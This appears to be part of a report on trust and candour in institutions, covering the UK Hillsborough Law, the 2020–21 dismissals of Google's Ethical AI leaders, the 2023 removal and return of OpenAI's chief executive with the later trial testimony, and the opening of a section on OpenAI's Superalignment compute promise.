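In 2026 Parliament was considering a bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, that would create a wider duty of candour for public officials. It is named after the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield, where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool fans. Lawless (2026) recounts in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* that an independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their mistakes and blamed the supporters. The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously in July 2026, after a delay over how it should apply to the intelligence services. It was still before the House of Lords in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*.

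The main duty would apply to inquiries and inquests. Under the bill, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), public bodies and officials would first have to notify an inquiry if they may have relevant information. When the person leading the inquiry directs them to help, they would have to provide that information, point out anything especially significant and correct any errors or omissions. This second step would make it harder to hide an important fact among many documents or leave a softened account uncorrected.

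The bill would also make leaders personally responsible, which the hospital duty does not. A public body's chief executive would have to take all reasonable steps to ensure that it complied. Anyone who broke the duty intending to obstruct an investigation could go to prison for up to two years. So could anyone who had received a direction and was then reckless about obstructing the investigation. An honest mistake would not be a crime, so the penalty should frighten staff less than one that applied to every inaccurate answer. A separate offence would cover seriously improper attempts to mislead the public.

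The duty could apply to private companies that had health and safety responsibilities in connection with an incident, or that had supplied a public body with a service that significantly affected the public. The ministry's example is a company whose defective software causes harm on the scale of the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to wrongful convictions. The duty could similarly apply to a company that supplied an AI model to a public body.

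The bill's immediate effect on hospitals would be limited, because most incidents never lead to an inquiry or inquest. Public Law Project's *Public Office Bill HoC Report Briefing* (2026) argued that the duty should also cover investigations by ombudsmen and inspectorates, partly so that they could identify systemic problems earlier. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, the government plans to extend the duty to some of these, and to investigations of serious healthcare incidents, including major maternity reviews. Even then, the duty to assist would begin only after someone had decided to investigate. Public bodies would also have to adopt codes of ethics that cover candour in their everyday work, but a nurse deciding whether to report an error would still have to judge how her manager would react.

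## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2021

The earliest of the five disputes began at Google in November 2020, when managers ordered researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Within three months, both leaders of the company's Ethical AI team were gone. The team mostly studied social harms such as bias, rather than the catastrophes that later safety teams worry about. But like those teams, it criticised the products of the company it worked for.

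Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI team in 2017. Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist known for showing that face-analysis software often failed on dark-skinned women, joined as co-leader in 2018. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) credits the team with some influence. For instance, it helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to public figures, although rivals sold broader ones. But relations between the team's leaders and management were already strained. The leaders had complained to Jeff Dean, the head of research, about how Google treated women. In September 2020 they learned that 40 employees had met to discuss the future of language models without anyone from their team.

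### The paper and the ultimatum

Gebru and Mitchell wrote the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with the linguist Emily Bender, a graduate student and three members of their own team. It gathered earlier findings on the energy used to train language models and on biases in their training text, which is too large for anyone to check properly. It contained no new experiments. Google had recently built one language model, BERT, into its search engine.

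Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval the next day, according to Vice. In late November a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her about a week. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of the paper's supposed faults, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not give her. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. She said in an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* that she received only another order to retract the paper.

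On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise she would leave once she had prepared her team. Her colleagues' later letter, quoted in Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert*, also lists meetings with the team and an explanation of what research Google would accept among her conditions. Dean said she demanded the names and exact feedback of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted.

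The same day, Gebru emailed an internal mailing list for women and their allies. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them, and suggested looking for pressure from outside the company. Kacholia replied the next day that Google couldn't agree to Gebru's conditions and that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed. Kacholia also said parts of the email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

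Dean told staff that Google had accepted Gebru's decision to resign. Gebru said Google had fired her, though she later clarified that nobody had told her this directly, as Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* reports. The two sides agree on most of the events. Gebru had offered to leave later, and Google made her leave at once, partly because of an email that wasn't a resignation. Her exit therefore looks more like a dismissal. Vice reported that California law treats workers as fired if they name a leaving date and their employer ends the job immediately, but Gebru had only offered to agree on a date.

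### Quality control or censorship

Dean said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had shared it only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. Gebru's supporters believed Google was censoring research that threatened a profitable product.

Google's rules made both explanations plausible. The standard review checked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. The Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin reported that in June 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review and asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying any of dozens of subjects, including China, religion and bias in Google's own services. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this second review. Information Age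 reports that Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but "never for the quality of the literature review".

If the same process covers trade secrets, legal risk, tone and scholarship, an order to withdraw a paper could be about any of them. An executive who has read the reviewers' complaints about missing citations can sincerely call it quality control, while an author who has seen papers with similar gaps get through, and can't find out who objected, can sincerely call it censorship. Google told Simonite that managers had withheld details partly because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback inside the company, but withholding them gave her another reason to distrust the managers.

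An open letter from Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group supporting Gebru, cited internal data showing that 41% of approvals came after the deadline set by the two-week rule. If the figure is right, lateness alone can't explain why managers withdrew this paper after it had been approved.

Dean's complaint about scholarship had more substance. At a staff meeting in February 2021, he objected to citing environmental figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring more accurate ones. Gebru defended the citation. But authors can usually fix a weak section, Gebru had asked how to revise hers, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

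Google's treatment of other papers also supports the charge of censorship. Dave and Dastin found at least three cases in which officials had asked authors not to portray Google's technology negatively. In one, a senior manager told authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide real challenges. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of another paper, complained that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Google said it was correcting inaccurate legal terms, but that hardly explains those two changes.

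The faults Dean described may well have been real, but they don't explain the secrecy or the refusal to allow revisions. Google could have made the charge of censorship easier to test by giving authors written reasons and a chance to respond. An outside reader could then have checked whether Google had approved favourable papers with the same faults.

### Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell wrote a script to search her corporate email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. In January 2021 Google locked her account, saying she had downloaded many files and shared them with people outside the company. It fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google cited breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business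 documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

Both accounts could be true. Google had good reason to forbid employees to take colleagues' private data, whatever their motive. But Mitchell also had reason to fear losing the evidence, since Google had cut off Gebru's email as soon as it ended her employment. An independent office that could preserve an employee's records would have reduced that conflict. In 2026, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers over how they had handled information.

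Google said it had followed the recommendations of investigators and a review committee. But it gave Mitchell's team little explanation at a meeting called at short notice, according to a source in The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Her colleagues therefore had to rely on Google's word for the findings when they were least inclined to trust the company.

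### Who lost trust in whom

On 16 December 2020 the Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to remove Kacholia from their reporting line. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Eidelson and Bergen (2020) in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. They also wanted Kacholia and Dean to apologise to Gebru, and wanted Google to offer Gebru a more senior job.

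The team alleged an integrity violation, because it believed Google had retaliated against Gebru for her research and then wrongly called her dismissal a resignation. Gebru also alleged a benevolence violation when she wrote that the company didn't value her humanity or her expertise.

Google's managers had also lost trust. They accused Gebru of bypassing the review process and behaving unsuitably for a manager, and accused Mitchell of taking confidential data. Some employees had found Gebru hard to work with before the dispute over the paper. One researcher told Simonite that colleagues avoided some technical topics around her because they feared arguments about race and gender. Her supporters might reply that the discomfort came from the problems she raised, and Gebru said one such argument had been productive.

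### Apologies and reforms

Pichai wrote to all staff on 9 December 2020 that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and made some people question their place at Google, and he apologized for that. He accepted responsibility for restoring their trust and promised a review of how the company had handled her exit. He did not describe it as a firing or a resignation (The Week, 2020). Gebru summed up his message as "I'm sorry for how it played out", according to NPR's *Google CEO Apologizes, Vows To Restore Trust After Black Scientist's Ouster* (2020).

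Pichai's memo regretted the effects and promised to do better but, unlike Ms Ballou's apology in the accountant experiments, admitted no wrong. It would still qualify as an apology under the English duty of candour, but the duty also requires an account of the facts, which Google never gave staff. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reports that the company declined to disclose the findings of its review when it ended in February 2021.

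Dean apologised that month, saying Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity". He admitted to clumsiness, a competence violation, but the team had accused Google of retaliation and dishonesty. NDTV reports that his email to staff contained no direct apology to Gebru. The table shows Google's other measures, which were more substantial.

| Response | Wrong admitted | Loss imposed or future conduct bound |
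|---|---|---|
| Pichai's memo | None | None, beyond a promised review |
| Dean's apology | Lack of sensitivity | None |
| Diversity goals in vice-presidents' pay | None | Possible loss of pay if executives missed the goals |
| Human resources review of sensitive exits | None | An extra check, run by the company itself |
| New research review procedure | Dean called the old rules confusing | Clearer steps, but still under management's control |
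| New head for ten responsible AI teams | None | A new reporting line, still under Dean |

The new review began with a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and executives said most papers would need no extra vetting. But a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The new rules could therefore make reviews more predictable but give authors less independence. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that authors gained a right to appeal or to learn who had objected to their work.

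The new head was Marian Croak, a Black vice-president and respected engineer who had earlier asked Gebru for a copy of the paper. Her appointment apparently took Kacholia out of the team's reporting line, as its members had asked. But Alex Hanna, a member of the team, said in The Verge that they were "the last to know about" the reorganisation. Croak asked staff to hold her fully responsible for turning the situation around, although she had played no reported part in causing it. Severn Trent's new chief executive had been in a similar position, but he had replaced the people responsible, whereas Croak reported to one of them.

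Google fired Mitchell hours after Dean's apology. Even if her dismissal was justified, the team lost its other leader before staff could see whether the new procedures would change anything.

### What happened afterwards

According to No Tech For Tyrants' *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*, 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 outside supporters signed an open letter condemning Gebru's removal. The signatories wanted an explanation to the team from Dean and Kacholia, a public account of the decision, and a firm commitment to academic freedom. Google withheld the findings, so the demand for a public account went unmet, and the new review rules only partly addressed the demand for academic freedom.

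David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over its treatment of Gebru. AI News (2021) also reports that another employee, Vinesh Kannan, resigned. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google. The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and the academic Luke Stark turned down a $60,000 grant. Gebru began raising money for an independent research institute and told Simonite she couldn't imagine returning to the industry soon.

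By this report's test, trust between Google's executives and the team's two leaders did not recover, because neither side depended on the other again. There is less evidence about the colleagues who stayed. In a CNN Business report republished by Soga TV, one said they had "no faith" in Dean's note, but that was just after he sent it. Some of the people who trusted Google least had left, so later calm among the rest would be weak evidence that trust had recovered.

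Google has since reorganised this work several times. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that the company's main internal AI ethics review group lost its leader and faced restructuring in January 2024. That April, Pichai moved responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, according to MediaPost's *Google Consolidates Teams To Accelerate AI In Products*. In February 2025 Google dropped its diversity hiring targets, which presumably left fewer goals for judging executives (Carrier Management, 2025). Dean left in August 2026 amid wider staff discontent at DeepMind, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

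That month Google also told staff it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The team would gain some distance from the people who want to release the models, but its new managers' job includes defending Google's interests to governments, so they too may have reasons to prefer reassuring results.

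## OpenAI's board and Sam Altman, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Google's Ethical AI team, OpenAI's directors had the power to remove a leader they distrusted. On 17 November 2023 they removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By 21 November they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him gave up their seats.

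The directors gave the public no examples of what Altman had hidden. Much of the evidence emerged only because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competing AI company, sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the company's charitable mission. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) describes the partial depositions that became public in January 2026. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial that spring, a jury heard from most of the people involved.

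Nearly all of these witnesses had something at stake. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats over the affair. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, have since co-founded separate AI companies. But Sutskever also still held OpenAI shares when he gave his deposition, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His evidence against Altman went against that financial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

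### Sutskever's memo

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The three independent directors were Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora.

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns about him (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Sutskever had been considering the removal for at least a year. In his sworn deposition of October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he explains that it hadn't seemed feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He held back, like the directors with doubts in Westphal and Bednar's survey, but unlike them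 he may have judged his colleagues correctly.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

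Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her account with the other people involved. He had written, for example, that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When the lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

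A long list of incidents from one informant can look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose ten incidents are each twice as likely under a dishonest chief executive as under an honest one. If ten people report them independently, a director should multiply the odds of dishonesty by 2^10, or about 1,000. But if one colleague picked the ten worst exchanges from several years of messages, many honest executives could have produced ten that looked as bad. The director should then raise the odds much less and call other people who may know what happened.

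### The complaints and the evidence for them

Toner, an independent director, testified that Altman was dismissed over a "pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single act. McCauley, another independent director, described "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She had also heard that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty.

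The best-supported complaint is about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley also testified that Altman had not told the board. A third director at the time, Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without "any semblance of board communication", according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but the other two accounts don't depend on hers.

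Altman, Brockman and Sutskever presumably knew about the launch, so the complaint is that they didn't tell the directors whose job was to check them, rather than that they lied. None of the directors' published testimony mentions a rule that would have required Altman to tell them about a new product. Boeing's managers also told their directors about safety only when they chose to, and no rule required them to do more.

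The second complaint was that Altman had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, which invests in other companies. Altman testified that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had temporarily been its general partner, the party that legally controls such a fund, because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares (Lopatto, 2026). In that answer, he explained why he held the position but didn't say whether he had told the directors about it. They needed to know about his interest in the fund to judge whether it created a conflict.

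The most serious complaint is about safety reviews. OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group, reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need this review. She then asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that, when asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth, she said he had not.

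Sutskever had included this episode in his memo, and he identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo in his deposition. But he conceded that he knew about the episode only second-hand and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati's testimony is much better evidence because she spoke to both Altman and Kwon, but she could confirm only that their accounts differed. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon might have told him and Murati different things.

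If the statement was false, it misled Murati rather than the board. That still matters to oversight, because Murati led the company's safety work and directors relied on people like her for information. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a board can't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and falsely saying that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question and had no knowledge of what Altman had done.

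Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the deployment safety board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI had weak control over its business partner, but it isn't evidence that Altman lied about the release.

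The remaining complaints are about how Altman treated his executives. Murati said he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". Sutskever recalled Altman giving him and a colleague conflicting accounts of how the company would be run. According to The Ringer (2026), Toner said Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths" to steer them.

A dishonest manager could behave like this, but so could a disorganised one who hates disappointing people. Murati's evidence supports both readings. She testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive, but she also called her concerns "completely management related". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes at length from a list of complaints she wrote in September 2022, apparently for Altman himself. She complained of "constant panic", changing priorities, and hearing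 his concerns from other people. She also wrote that he would tell her someone was failing and then add that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong, a caveat that someone trying to deceive her would have had little reason to include.

### Altman's answer under oath

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial, says Musk wanted control* (2026). He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings and called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

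Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he always told the truth. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that Altman said he typically did, but had told the occasional lie. Altman also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal, and said that the next morning the directors had asked him to come back.

Altman admitted that trust had broken down and expressed regret, but denied intending to deceive. People who believe him will see a competence violation where the directors saw an integrity violation. Based on the apology experiments, anyone facing an unproven accusation of dishonesty would do well to reply this way, whether guilty or innocent, so the reply isn't evidence of whether Altman meant to deceive.

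A misunderstanding could explain the complaint about the safety review, since Altman and Kwon could have come away from the same conversation with different ideas about it. It is harder to explain that way why two directors never received an announcement about ChatGPT. Altman might have thought ChatGPT too minor to mention, but that would still be poor judgement about what directors needed to know.

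### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so they didn't have to decide whom to believe. The law gave him two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal.

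The verdict did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they were wrong to dismiss him, and a verdict for Musk on the merits would not have decided this either. Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. The lawyers argued about the 2023 dismissal because it affected Altman's credibility and the nonprofit's control over the company. A jury could have disbelieved everything Altman said about the board and still found that OpenAI owed Musk nothing.

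### Why the removal failed within days

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day and also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned in protest that day. In a statement by OpenAI (2023), the directors said that Altman's lack of candour was hindering the board's ability "to exercise its responsibilities". They didn't describe anything he had said or left out.

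The employees had little reason to take the directors' word for it. Most of them knew Altman, but Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office only about as often as the board met, and he didn't think Toner attended every meeting in person. Sutskever and Murati were best placed to explain the decision, because their concerns had started it. But Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor. According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realise that her own support would have legitimized it.

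Murati remembered events differently, testifying that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A person can find a manager deceptive at times and still prefer him to the collapse of the company. But because Murati stayed silent, employees were choosing between Altman and the board without an important piece of evidence.

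More than 750 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, with Murati's name first. They criticized "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". The letter is good evidence that the directors had failed to persuade the signatories, but poor evidence on whether Altman had been candid, because many of them can't have known what he had allegedly done.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. It had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman, so they could leave and still work with him and their colleagues. Microsoft also took part in the bargaining. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new arrangement, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. McCauley had once been cautiously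 optimistic about OpenAI because its nonprofit structure was supposed to "resist pressure from investors". That structure prevented Microsoft from voting the directors out, but Microsoft could still put pressure on them by offering jobs to the people OpenAI needed.

On Sunday night, Murati texted Altman that the employees' letter wouldn't change the directors' minds because they didn't care if everyone quit. By early Monday, the directors had chosen an outsider, Emmett Shear, as the new interim chief executive. Later that morning, Murati told a Microsoft executive that the directors were close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed the letter. After he switched sides, only three directors still supported firing Altman, and one of them, D'Angelo, had already been looking for a compromise.

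Sutskever testified that he switched sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He described a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but not at that point. He had also expected employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

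Sutskever may also have had a financial motive. He had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares, according to Heath, and they would have lost much of their value if the staff had left. He testified that he was not concerned about losing them. But he could have acted on either motive without starting to believe Altman. He later said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal, but in court he still confirmed that he had written of a pattern of lying.

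### How candid the directors were

The directors complained that Altman told them too little for them to do their job. When they dismissed him, they didn't give employees or investors enough information to judge the decision. A chief executive has a duty to inform the board that a board doesn't have to its staff, so the directors' failure was less serious than the one they alleged, but it may have led to them losing their seats.

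The board's statement was also misleading about how the directors had reached the decision. It referred to "a deliberative review process", but Sutskever called the process rushed and attributed that to the board's inexperience. He wasn't aware of anyone on the board speaking to the witnesses he had named. Directors who had investigated so little should not have described their work as deliberative, especially in a statement accusing Altman of a lack of candour.

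Other parts of the statement soon turned out to be wrong, though the directors may have believed them. They said they expected a seamless transition and had "the utmost confidence" in Murati, but they replaced her within about two days. On the Sunday they said they stood firmly by their decision, but Altman testified that they had asked him back on the Saturday. A text he sent Murati that weekend supports his account. In it, he asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If he was right, the directors' public position was much firmer than their private one.

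The directors also considered merging OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board about the proposal that weekend, though he didn't know which side had made the first approach. He was very unhappy about it, while the other directors were much more supportive. Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto. Employees who later heard about it could reasonably wonder whether the directors had told them everything about their plans, although it is normal to discuss an emergency merger in private.

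In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, which he considered close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported her leaving. An executive could reasonably have lost some trust in her over the article. The dispute could also have given Toner a personal reason to vote against Altman, though the other three directors voted the same way.

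The case for secrecy was that Altman might have pressured witnesses or rallied allies if he had known about the inquiry. He clearly was able to rally allies. The directors may also have wanted to protect Murati and Sutskever, who would have had to keep working with him if the vote had failed. But they could have questioned a few of the people in the memo, such as Kwon, and put the main allegations to Altman on the day of the vote. They could then have given the staff two or three examples they had checked. The ChatGPT launch would have been an easy one to use, because the directors knew about it first-hand and could have cited it without exposing an informant.

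### The review and the new board

Altman returned with a new board of three. OpenAI announced that Bret Taylor, a technology executive, would be chair, alongside the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The new directors promised an independent review, which a committee of Taylor and Summers oversaw.

The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, more than two weeks after the decision to rehire Altman. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words. It did not publish the report itself, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

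WilmerHale reached several conclusions, according to the summary:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the removal.
- The directors' public statement accurately gave their decision and their reasons.
- Concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors did not cause the decision.
- The directors acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
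- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary leaves out whether Altman had been candid. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors gave their real reasons, but not that those reasons were true. The phrase "did not mandate removal" also sets a very low standard, since a chief executive could mislead a board several times without the board being legally or practically obliged to dismiss him. WilmerHale briefed Taylor and Summers several times, so the new directors must have known more than they published, but outsiders had to rely on their word.

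The conclusion about product safety covers less than it appears to. Murati's testimony concerns what Altman said about a safety review, not whether the model was dangerous. The old directors could have been untroubled by GPT-4 Turbo itself but very troubled by a false statement about how OpenAI had checked it. Those two worries are hard to separate for people overseeing AI safety, because a later model might be dangerous and they would have only such a statement to judge it by.

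Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored Altman, although they were not investigating themselves and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Finding against Altman in March would have risked the same revolt that had defeated their predecessors. The old directors should have commissioned the review before they voted, when its findings could still have affected the decision with less disruption.

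At the same time, OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, set up more board committees, and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline. It also elected three directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, all with experience of running large organisations. Campbell testified that she worried the directors who had joined after the crisis lacked the safety experience of those who had left. The company later added a safety committee.

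The hotline let employees report problems without going through Altman, which could have helped Murati in 2022. The conflict policy addressed the kind of problem the start-up fund had raised. But Altman still had large interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. At the trial, Molo questioned him about his stake of roughly a third in Helion, a nuclear-energy company that is due to supply OpenAI's data centres. Such a stake is not necessarily improper if the directors know about it and decide the contracts without him.

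None of the published changes required Altman to report specific things to the directors or imposed a lasting loss on him. His only visible penalty was losing his board seat for about three and a half months, until March 2024. OpenAI kept the executive its directors had accused and replaced most of the directors, whereas Severn Trent repaired its relationship with its regulator after replacing the managers who had supplied false figures.

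### Whose trust recovered

Several people lost trust in each other during the affair, and the four questions have different answers for each of them.

| Who lost trust in whom | Violation alleged | Response | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and McCauley in Altman | Integrity: withholding facts and resisting oversight | They voted to dismiss him, then gave up their seats | Both repeated their criticism under oath in 2026 |
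| Sutskever in Altman | Integrity: a pattern of lying | He voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the letter for his return | He left in 2024. By his October 2025 deposition, they had not spoken for about a year |
| Murati in Altman | Mostly competence, with some deception | She complained in writing, then backed his return | She worked under him again, but later left and criticised him under oath |
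| D'Angelo in Altman | Integrity: a lack of candour | He voted to dismiss Altman, then stayed on the new board | He joined the unanimous endorsement of Altman in March 2024 |
| Staff in the old board | Competence: a damaging process with little explanation | They threatened to leave | Three of the four directors left, so staff did not have to trust them again |
| Altman in the old board | Integrity: doubts that its stated reason was complete | New directors and a review | He worked with D'Angelo again, but not with the other three |

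D'Angelo is the best candidate for someone who regained trust in Altman. He voted to remove Altman, then stayed on a board that depended on Altman for information, and he had access to a review that few other people have seen. He may have concluded that the memo was unfair or that the company couldn't survive another dismissal, and his endorsement is compatible with both. If he concluded the latter, his staying on the board would be weak evidence of whether he believed Altman.

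The new directors' confidence in Altman does not show that trust was repaired, because they had never lost trust in him. Zico Kolter, who joined in August 2024, testified that in his experience on the board, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. By then most of the people whose experience contradicted his had left, so the board's renewed confidence came more from their departure than from anyone changing their mind.

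The effect on oversight is less clear. If Adams and Ferreira are right that chief executives share more with friendly boards, Altman may have told the new directors things he would have kept from the old ones. But the events of November 2023 showed any future director how hard it would be to act on such information. Altman now sits on the board that decides who runs the company, and when Molo asked whether he would ever fire himself, Altman said he had "no current plans to do so".

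## OpenAI's promise of computing power and its exit agreements, 2024

Six months after Altman's return, two complaints about how OpenAI treated its own staff became public on the same day, Friday 17 May 2024. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of the team studying how to control future AI, wrote that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised a large amount for that work but, according to former staff, never came close to providing it. The news site Vox reported that the company made departing employees choose between never criticising it and losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat to the shares within six days.

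### Twenty per cent of what, and by when

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Leike and Sutskever, and gave it four years to find a way to control AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

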